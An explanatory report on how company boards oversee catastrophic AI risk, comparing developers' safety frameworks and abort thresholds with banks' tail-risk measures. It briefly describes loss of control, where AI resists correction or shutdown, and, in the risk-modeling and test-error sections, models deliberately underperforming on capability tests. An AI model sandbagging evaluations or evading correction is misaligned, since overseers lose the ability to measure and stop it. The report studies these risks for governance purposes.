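# Board oversight of catastrophic AI risk, and abort thresholds alongside financial limits

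## What boards do, and why AI companies set safety limits

Board oversight of catastrophic AI risk is the part of a company director's job that concerns the risk of AI causing mass deaths, vast economic damage or a lasting loss of human control over AI. It arises at the few companies, known as frontier developers, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have published policies that require them to strengthen a model's safeguards, or in some cases to stop, if tests produce certain results. The strictest such rule is an abort threshold, a level of measured danger, fixed in advance, at which the company must stop training, internal use or release. AI companies have had safety limits only since 2023. Boards have far longer experience with financial limits, such as a maximum level of debt or a minimum level of cash, and they have committees and auditors to check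 compliance.

### Who runs a company

Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and management (the chief executive and other executives) runs it day to day. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. All other states have a similar rule, according to a corporate law textbook on Open Casebook. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove one by majority vote, with or without cause, but they cannot order the company to launch or withdraw a product.

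The directors choose the chief executive and can dismiss that person. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to the law, lists hiring and firing executives alongside long-term strategy as the board's responsibilities. The board delegates nearly everything else to management. At an AI company, that includes deciding which model to train next and when to sell access to it. The board can take back such a decision, since management's authority comes from the board, but it seldom does because directors meet a few times a year and managers work on the matter every day.

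Boards split their work among committees. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) found that most boards of American public companies have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees. The usual committees handle the accounts, executive pay and the choice of new directors. Under Delaware law, a board can give almost all its powers to a committee, even one with a single director. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that must go to a shareholder vote. A board could therefore give two or three directors full authority to halt a model, or it could set up a safety committee that only gives advice. Outsiders could not tell which it had done from the committee's name alone.

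In principle, a board can act quickly. Directors can meet by telephone, or act without meeting if they all consent in writing. They can also sign a consent that takes effect when a stated event happens, as long as it takes effect within 60 days. This is close to a stop order signed in advance, though a director can revoke the consent before the event.

### What part-time directors can know

The average director of a public company spends 321 hours a year on the job, or about eight working weeks, including travel to meetings, according to a survey by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart. The National Association of Corporate Directors found in 2025 that independent directors' yearly commitment had grown from under 250 hours to over 300 in a decade. It doubts that the figure can rise much further without raising questions about independence. A director who is at the company every day starts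 to resemble the managers the board is supposed to judge.

Directors therefore depend on what management tells them. For a director to learn that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, employees have to run the right test, see the result as alarming and persuade their superiors to include it in the board's papers. At each step, the news can be understated or lost without anyone lying.

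Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from carefully chosen experts. The State of Delaware adds that directors must read such reports critically, but a court will find a lapse of care only if there was gross negligence. Without some such protection, few people would agree to serve. But it leaves a director who has received a reassuring report with little legal reason to investigate further, so it matters a great deal whether someone outside management has checked the report first.

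### How a board watches money

Management proposes a yearly budget and the board approves it, usually along with a spending limit that management needs permission to exceed. During the year, the finance department reports cash, debt and profit against the plan. Some boards also approve a risk appetite, a statement of how much of each kind of risk the company will accept. They use it to set limits, and exceeding one triggers a predetermined response.

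An audit committee then checks whether the figures are true. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, federal law has required a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors. The act also makes that committee, rather than the chief executive, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The auditor tests the accounts against standards that all companies share and can refuse to approve them. Many companies also have an internal audit unit that checks controls and reports to the committee. Directors told Spencer Stuart that audit committee work took more hours than work on their other main committees.

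MPower Financing, which lends to international students, is a recent example of a board acting under financial pressure. The law firm Cooley (2026) recounts that MPower tried and failed to sell new shares in late 2024, while its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025. Two existing lenders offered a rescue on harsh terms. They would lend more money and gain the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, in 2021. Converting the debt would raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. The directors appointed by the lenders recused themselves from the vote. A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for a better offer and approved the deal.

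The existing shareholders did badly out of this, and some of them sued. Still, it is a very clear example of a limit at work. Anyone with access to the bank statements could check the cash balance, without needing a theory of what insolvency might look like. The contract named a date, and the lenders had both the power to enforce the condition and a reason to do so.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

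MPower, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are all public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a wider duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its public share offering document, gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. According to Cooley, directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider outsiders' interests only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests.

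If a model looked dangerous, being a public benefit corporation would probably matter less than the name suggests, because an ordinary board can already halt a product. Delaware's business judgment rule is a presumption that courts will not second-guess directors who decide with care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. An ordinary board would also have a financial reason to stop, since a catastrophe would ruin the shareholders along with everyone else. The wider duty of a public benefit corporation's directors makes a difference when stopping would protect strangers but lose the shareholders money they will never recover. Those directors may stop anyway, while directors of an ordinary company would have to find a financial reason.

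Directors may stop, but the statute does not require them to. When they balance the three interests, it treats them as having met their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a person of "ordinary, sound judgment" could accept. A board that studied the danger would have the same protection whether it continued or stopped. The people at risk cannot enforce the balance under the statute, since only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over it. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board sets the objectives and picks the standards for measuring them.

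The first court ruling on these duties concerned the MPower rescue. On 29 July 2026 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the shareholders' claim that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. When an ordinary company sells control of itself, its directors must seek the best price for shareholders. Cook held that this rule does not fit directors who must balance three interests. The shareholders lost because they challenged only the search for a better price and never alleged that the committee had failed to inform itself about the other two interests. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that such boards should have considerable protection and flexibility. Their reading seems fair, although their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, is also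 counsel on Anthropic's share offering. But a dispute over a loan, dismissed before trial, is thin evidence of how a court would treat a board that had released a dangerous model.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The companies' boards differ considerably in how much they oversee besides AI. Anthropic's board oversees a company that does little except build AI models and sell access to them, while Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, answers to the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, which also oversees a search engine, an advertising business and self-driving cars.

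A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it measures dangerous capabilities and what it does when they appear. Developers usually start from a harm and work out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm much more likely. They then test each new model for that ability. If the model reaches a set level, called a capability threshold, the policy requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters that block dangerous requests, but only some thresholds require a stop.

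AI companies' safety limits tend to address the same dangers, though not every company covers all of them or defines them the same way. In biological misuse, a model guides people through making a pathogen they could not have made alone. In cyber misuse, a model finds software flaws and writes attacks that exploit them, faster or more cheaply than human experts could. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct them or shut them down.

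The remaining one, AI that speeds up AI research, is harmful mostly through its effect on the other three. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner, with less time to test for them. A board that meets once a quarter may then be reading a risk report about a model the company has already replaced.

These policies began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse. Anthropic published the first full framework that September, with rising safety levels modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI's framework followed in December and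 Google DeepMind's in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below it.

AI companies set safety limits partly because governments, which had no rules of their own, were asking for them, and partly because many people at the companies thought the danger was real. The limits were conditional, so a developer could keep building while saying where it would stop, which suited both sides of the argument over slowing AI down. It also makes sense to set the stopping point early, because the week of a product launch is a bad time to decide how much danger is too much. But a company that writes its own limit can rewrite it, and in 2023 and 2024 nobody outside the companies had the power to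 enforce one. California's act now requires the larger developers to publish a framework and follow it, though it leaves most of the content to them.

### The pressure of a stock market listing

Anthropic, one of these companies, went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called it the largest initial public offering in history. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Halting a major model would now affect the company's share price within minutes.

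Listing has also reduced the stake shareholders need to sue the directors over their balancing duty, whether they want more caution or less. While a public benefit corporation is private, shareholders need 2% of its shares to sue, a stake that would have been worth roughly $30 billion at the offer price. Once it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough.

Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes on general shareholder matters, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Nasdaq excuses such companies from several requirements about independent directors but still requires an independent audit committee. It has no equivalent requirement for catastrophic risk. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic's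 board decide whether to release a dangerous model. By contrast, an independent committee and an outside auditor oversee the company's finances, backed by two decades of federal law.

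## Tail risk and how it is measured

Banks have measured rare, very large losses for decades, and a board that wanted to monitor catastrophic risk as closely as its finances would probably start with their methods. Tail risk is the chance of an outcome far worse than the usual range. The name comes from probability graphs, which are high in the middle, where the common outcomes lie, and taper into tails at the ends. If the graph tapers slowly, the distribution has a fat tail, and losses many times worse than any in an ordinary year are rare but likely enough to matter.

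### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Value-at-risk is the loss that a firm will exceed with no more than a set probability over a set period. A bank with a one-day 99% value-at-risk of $10 million should lose more than that on no more than about one trading day in a hundred. If L is the loss and α is the confidence level (0.99 for this bank), the formula is:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α

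Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst slice of outcomes, which at 99% means the worst 1%. It is the average of value-at-risk over every confidence level from α up to 1:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from α to 1

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, defines expected shortfall more briefly in *The market risk framework* (2019) as the average of all potential losses above the value-at-risk. The two definitions agree when losses vary smoothly but can differ when only a few loss amounts are possible, in which case the integral is correct.

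Suppose that over the coming year, firm A has a 2% chance of losing $1 billion, while firm B has a 1.5% chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.5% chance of losing $200 billion. Otherwise, neither loses anything. The 99% value-at-risk is $1 billion for both, because each has more than a 1% chance of losing at least $1 billion but no more than a 1% chance of losing more than that.

Firm A loses $1 billion in all of its worst 1% of outcomes, so its expected shortfall, the average of those losses, is also $1 billion. Firm B loses $200 billion in half of its worst 1% of outcomes and $1 billion in the other half, so its expected shortfall is (0.5 × $200 billion) + (0.5 × $1 billion) = $100.5 billion.

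| Measure over one year | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $20 million | $1.015 billion |
| 97.5% value-at-risk | $0 | $0 |
| 99% value-at-risk | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 99.9% value-at-risk | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| 99% expected shortfall | $1 billion | $100.5 billion |

Value-at-risk depends heavily on where the cutoff falls. At 97.5% it is zero for both firms, since each has a 98% chance of losing nothing. At 99.9% it captures firm B's disaster, but a firm with a 0.05% chance of the same disaster would still have the same value-at-risk as firm A.

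Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than value-at-risk, however, because it depends on how large the losses beyond a given level are, where data are thinnest, as well as how often losses pass that level. If firm B's analysts estimated its disaster loss at $20 billion instead of $200 billion, its 99% value-at-risk would stay at $1 billion, but its expected shortfall would drop to $10.5 billion.

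### Why bank regulators changed measures

Market risk is the risk of losing money when the prices of assets such as shares, bonds and currencies move. The Basel Committee introduced capital requirements for it in 1996 and let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that value-at-risk left out any loss with less than a 1% chance of occurring, which rewarded banks for holding positions that looked safe in normal conditions but had large tail risks. For example, a trader who sells protection against a market crash collects a fee every month and almost never pays out. The trade adds income but may barely change the value-at-risk.

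Value-at-risk models that had looked cautious for more than three years failed repeatedly in the financial crisis. Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti (2017), in *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing*, recount a Federal Reserve analysis in which the average bank's losses never exceeded its value-at-risk between December 2003 and April 2007, then exceeded it six times between June 2007 and March 2008. They infer that a bank with capital equal to its value-at-risk would have come close to bankruptcy six times. This inference is too strong, because banks had to hold more capital than that.

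In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second value-at-risk figure based on a period of market stress, but this figure also left out losses beyond the 1% cutoff. Its 2016 rules, revised in 2019, replaced both figures with a 97.5% expected shortfall. For a bell-shaped distribution this changes almost nothing, because the 99% value-at-risk is 2.33 standard deviations above the average loss and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. With a fat tail, expected shortfall is noticeably larger, so the banks with the most tail risk need more capital.

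Governments have been slow to adopt the change. Canada and Japan have put the new rules into force, but the EU will not apply them until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). Britain plans to start using the new internal models in 2028, and the United States published a new proposal in March 2026 with no start date.

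### When the loss is bigger than the company

Firm B's expected shortfall of $100.5 billion includes every loss in full, whether or not the company could pay it. But shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Suppose firm B is worth $50 billion. If the $200 billion disaster happens, its owners lose $50 billion and the other $150 billion falls on outsiders, such as victims who cannot collect compensation and governments that step in. The owners' expected shortfall is (0.5 × $50 billion) + (0.5 × $1 billion) = $25.5 billion. The remaining $75 billion of the firm's expected shortfall falls on outsiders.

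A safeguard that eliminated the 0.5% annual chance of the $200 billion disaster would prevent an average of $1 billion in losses a year, but shareholders would have borne only $250 million of that. If the safeguard cost $400 million a year, a board that counted only shareholders' losses would reject it, even though it would prevent total losses of more than twice its cost.

A more valuable company has more to lose, which narrows the gap. Anthropic's share offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, enough on paper to cover firm B's disaster seven times over. But that valuation is based largely on expected future profits, many of which would disappear if its own model had caused the disaster. The company would probably have far less than $1.5 trillion left to pay victims.

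Risk standards differ on whose losses count. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare two international standards in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and deals mainly with risk to the organization. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Touzet and colleagues prefer the product safety definition because AI risk extends beyond the developer to society. A company could follow ISO 31000 carefully and still omit the $75 billion in losses to outsiders from its board papers.

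### Company losses, catastrophes and outcomes beyond price

A tail loss to the company is a rare loss large enough to wipe out much of the shareholders' investment. It need not harm anyone else, and sometimes the decision that causes it protects other people. Suppose a developer withdraws its best-selling model because tests suggest it could help an amateur make a pandemic virus. Revenue collapses and the share price halves. A report that measures only the company's money would count the withdrawal as a disaster and leave out the pandemic it may have prevented.

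A catastrophe can harm others without causing the company any financial loss. If criminals used an AI model to shut down hospitals and power grids, at a cost of $200 billion, and investigators never established which developer's model it was, victims would not know whom to sue. The company would face no claims, so its expected shortfall would not change, and its sales of security software might even rise. Requiring it to hold more capital or buy more insurance would not solve this problem, because there would still be no claims to pay.

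Human extinction is the clearest example of an outcome that nobody would survive to price. No insurer would pay a claim and no court would award damages. Share prices are a poor guide to this risk, because an investor who feared extinction would gain nothing by selling shares for cash that would also be worthless. A permanent loss of human control over AI is harder to classify if billions of people live on, since they might still have markets. It arguably belongs with extinction anyway if no human institution could still measure the damage and make anyone pay for it.

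Putting a monetary value on a catastrophe such as human extinction does not help much. If the loss is infinite, expected shortfall is infinite whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion, so a board cannot use it to tell whether a safeguard has reduced the risk. If the loss is finite, the result depends on the value assigned to each life. At $1 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people come to $8 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of that adds $8 billion to the average annual loss. At $10 million a life, it adds $80 billion. A board can compare probabilities, or decide how high a probability it will accept, without assigning a monetary value to lives.

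### What AI catastrophe lacks

Market risk models rely on a long record of prices, and the Basel Committee does not let banks use them for risks with too little price data. To qualify, a risk needs at least four real prices in a 90-day period, or at least 100 over a year. For risks that fail this test, the bank estimates its loss in a stress scenario and holds capital against that loss. Catastrophic AI risk would fail because no AI catastrophe has occurred.

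Catastrophic AI risk also lacks repeated trials. A bank can compare its model's forecast with its actual profit or loss every trading day. At a 99% confidence level, losses should exceed the forecast on two or three days a year, and ten such days indicate a problem with the model. Checking an estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe would take far longer. Ruling out a chance above 0.5% with 95% confidence would take about 600 years without a catastrophe. A decade without one is weak evidence of a low chance, because it has a 95% probability if the true chance is 0.5% a year and still has a 60% probability if the true chance is 5%. AI developers also replace their models every few months, so next year's trial would involve a different model.

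An absence of disasters provides some evidence about how likely they are. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on how common they have been. But that bound reflects the help attackers had at the time, and a new AI model could make the old rate irrelevant.

Most market losses have a limit. A bank that buys a bond cannot lose more than it paid. Some derivatives can lose more than the original stake, but a trader can usually describe the worst case in money. The only obvious limit on the harm from an AI catastrophe is the loss of everyone and everything.

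### Estimating AI risk without a record

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modeling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Developers' capability tests are only one input to an estimate of harm, which also has to cover who would misuse the model, what defenses they would face and how much damage they would do.

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research group SaferAI, have one of the more complete methods. They begin with scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cybercrime they counted 560 possible combinations and kept a small selection. They then split each scenario into four quantities:

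yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 groups each made five attempts a year, each attempt had a 2% chance of success, and each success caused $10 million of damage, the expected damage would be $100 million a year. The researchers first estimate these quantities for attackers without AI, using past incidents where they can.

One way to estimate how much AI adds to the risk is to ask experts to link test results to real attacks. An expert might look at a hard coding task and estimate how likely a criminal gang would be to build a certain kind of malware if it had a model that could reliably solve that task. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, then revise their answers. For each quantity, they give a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range.

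A computer then draws a value for every quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible damage and supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $5 billion in damage a year". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method and separates three ways AI can help attackers: more of their attacks succeed, they can launch more attacks, and they can go after richer and better defended victims.

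In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry more about disasters that nobody has identified. They argue that probabilities mean little when analysts cannot list all the possible events. They base their approach on a 2024 American terrorism insurance exercise, in which insurers were given a fictional car bombing in Atlanta, including the coordinates, wind speed and quantity of radioactive cesium, and were asked what they would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues want separate teams to write AI disaster scenarios in similar detail and insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each, with the process repeated many times.

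This would probably produce a longer and more concrete list of dangers. The probabilities would be much less reliable, because underwriters without a claims history are guessing. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked only for the cost of an attack, and for AI the probability may be harder to estimate than the cost.

### Where the numbers are weak

Small errors in estimating each step of an attack multiply. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If the chance is really 70% per step, it succeeds about 17% of the time, more than five times as often. Errors can also share a cause. Murray and colleagues assume that tests of a model reveal its full ability. If the testers did not try hard enough, or the model deliberately performed badly, every estimate based on those tests would be too low. The researchers expect that this uncertainty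 would outweigh all the others if they included it.

The method is weakest in the tail. To simulate damage, the researchers fit a curve with a fixed maximum to the experts' ranges. The curve's average is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6. With a minimum of zero and a most likely loss of $1 billion, a maximum of $10 billion gives an average of $2.3 billion, while a maximum of $200 billion gives $34 billion. The maximum can therefore dominate the result, although experts are least equipped to judge it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate fat-tailed risks, and they recommend modeling tail risks separately.

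Expected yearly damage also does not distinguish frequent small harms from a rare disaster. Ransomware that costs $1 billion every year has the same average as a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $200 billion, so a board that received only the average could not tell which it faced. For high-stakes decisions, Touzet and colleagues recommend a set of curves that show the chance of damage above each level and how much the experts disagree.

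Murray and colleagues also could not combine their scenarios into a single figure to compare with a company's risk tolerance. They favored attacks with historical precedents and did not model every route to harm. They think the bias toward familiar attacks may be justified over a 12-month horizon, when new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but unfamiliar attacks would matter most for catastrophic risk.

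There is little outside evidence that the estimates are right. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past incidents. The researchers also tried language models as substitutes for human experts, who can need up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. The models' estimates agreed closely with those of one of two human groups and were consistent across two similar tests, though consistent estimates can all be wrong. Murray and colleagues believe their method can support high-confidence claims about overall risk. That may become true for common cyberattacks, where analysts can compare forecasts with what happens, but it is hard to accept for catastrophes.

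Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. An engineer can often show that a physical part will hold under a given load. AI developers cannot yet give a comparable guarantee about a model, because its behavior comes from training rather than from individually designed parts, but they can still set abort thresholds.

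## Abort thresholds and how they are built

Developers seldom use the phrase "abort threshold". Their policies usually say that the company will "pause" or "halt" work on a model, and some state only an intention to stop if things look dangerous. An abort threshold is more specific. It is defined by seven things that are decided before there are test results to dispute, as in this invented example for a model that might help an amateur make a pandemic virus.

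| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Score out of 100 on a test of the practical steps in making a virus |
| Level | 80, where experts think an amateur could succeed with the model's help |
| Safety margin | 13 points, so the stop applies from a measured score of 67 |
| Required action | End training and cut off all access, including employees' access |
| Decider | The head of safety confirms the score, and only the board can overrule |
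| Deadline | 24 hours after the result |
| Condition for restarting | Outside testers spend 30 days trying to get dangerous help from the model and fail |

The indicator has to reflect what people could get a model to do with some extra effort. Users may write better prompts than the testers did, and a thief could retrain a stolen model, so testing the model only as it stands can understate the danger.

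The deadline and the restart condition are the easiest parts of an abort threshold to leave out. Without a deadline, management can keep ordering tests until one gives a lower score, and without a restart condition, it can resume as soon as the stop becomes expensive.

### Other thresholds and voluntary pauses

A capability threshold also has an indicator and a level, but it works as an abort threshold only if the company must stop when the required safeguards are not ready.

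In a discretionary pause, a company stops because its leaders think it should, without having set a threshold or a response beforehand. The decision may be wise, but nobody could have predicted it from the company's policy or accused the company of breaking a promise if it had carried on.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a set amount of damage. Other industries have long had such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and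 broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

Some laws also set thresholds for the amount of computing used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's act. Training compute is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

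### Should companies set a maximum risk?

Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because they limit harm directly. Capability thresholds rely on a proxy for harm that doesn't account for who would misuse the model or what defenses they would face.

Risk thresholds also let a company compare different dangers. It could accept the same expected number of deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons and divide its safety budget accordingly. With separate capability thresholds, it might accept far more risk in one field than in the other without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would give the company this benefit, but a threshold also requires management to act when the estimate exceeds it. Because the company sets the threshold before it sees the estimate, it cannot decide afterward that the estimated risk is acceptable. A regulator that sets a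 maximum risk also does not have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

The biggest objection is that the estimates are poor, for the same reasons that AI catastrophe is hard to model. Another is that AI has so many uses that someone must decide which effects count. For instance, Koessler and colleagues suggest covering harm to users and harm by criminals, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

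Employees who cannot change a limit fixed in advance may be tempted to understate the risk instead, and the estimate is uncertain enough that they could easily do so. One remedy is to split a biological attack into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and have different people estimate the risk at each stage. This would probably reduce deliberate understatement more than it reduces shared optimism, since all the assessors might trust the same test that makes the model look safer than it is.

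Someone then has to choose the number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The choice also depends on how many dangers a limit covers. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards, but replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A company that set a limit for each AI danger without adding them up could accept more total risk than it realized.

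The baseline is also a problem for AI. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already create, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform these decisions but not determine them. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that an estimate above the limit could require the company to notify its directors, who might have the power to veto the decision. This suits boards well because a director without technical training can have a view on whether a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths is tolerable, but would struggle to say what score on a virology test is too high.

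Since 2024, companies have mostly relied on capability thresholds without tying them to a stated level of risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities and lets them add probability estimates. California's act gives a severity (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident) but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) moves further from fixed numbers. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and relies instead on written arguments that the risk is low.

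### What developers have promised

Anthropic's 2023 policy made a fairly clear promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

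The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

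- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

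Neither rule covers probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge whether the arguments are strong enough, and the policy sets no deadline for starting a delay.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure provides little assurance anyway. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, which is the trap Koessler and colleagues describe.

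OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release at the "High" capability level and during development at "Critical". Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level, it must "halt further development". One way for AI that improves itself to reach Critical is to make a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Outsiders could at least argue about this indicator and the level set for it, but OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

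The 2025 version also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's, and an outsider could at least check whether OpenAI had made the public acknowledgment.

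Google DeepMind has softened its language on pausing. Under its May 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protections. Under the February 2025 version, the response "may" include a hold. The company also said that its adoption of these measures could depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

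Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, required the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help but was not enough on its own, the framework required Meta to withhold release. The framework had no separate clause about rivals, but "uniquely" may have a similar effect. If a competitor's model could already enable the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it.

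### Allowing for errors in the tests

Suppose danger begins at a true score of 80 on the invented virus test. The tests read 5 points low on average, perhaps because the testers do not get the model's best work, so a model exactly at the danger level will score 75 on average. The standard error is 5, so about two-thirds of that model's readings will fall between 70 and 80.

If the company sets its stop at 80, this model triggers it only when a reading comes out at least one standard error above average. That happens 16% of the time, so the company would miss the danger in about five cases out of six. To catch the model 95% of the time, the company has to subtract both the bias and a margin for random error:

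stop level = danger level − bias − 1.645 × standard error = 80 − 5 − 8.2 = 66.8

The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of readings lie above the point 1.645 standard errors below the average. The lower stop also halts harmless models more often. A model with a true score of 65 gives readings centered on 60 and has about a 9% chance of reaching 66.8.

| Stop set at | Chance of halting a model at 80 | Chance of halting a model at 75 | Chance of halting a model at 65 |
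|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 75 | 50% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 66.8 | 95% | 74% | 9% |
| 63.4 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

Correcting the bias would not improve this trade-off, because if the testers added 5 points to every reading and the company raised the stop by 5 points, the same models would pass and fail. More precise tests would make the trade-off much better. With a standard error of 2.5, a stop at about 71 would still catch 95% of models at the danger level and halt fewer than one in 100,000 models at 65.

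An unknown bias is more dangerous. If the readings were 10 points too low, perhaps because the model deliberately underperformed, the stop at 66.8 would catch a model at the danger level only 74% of the time.

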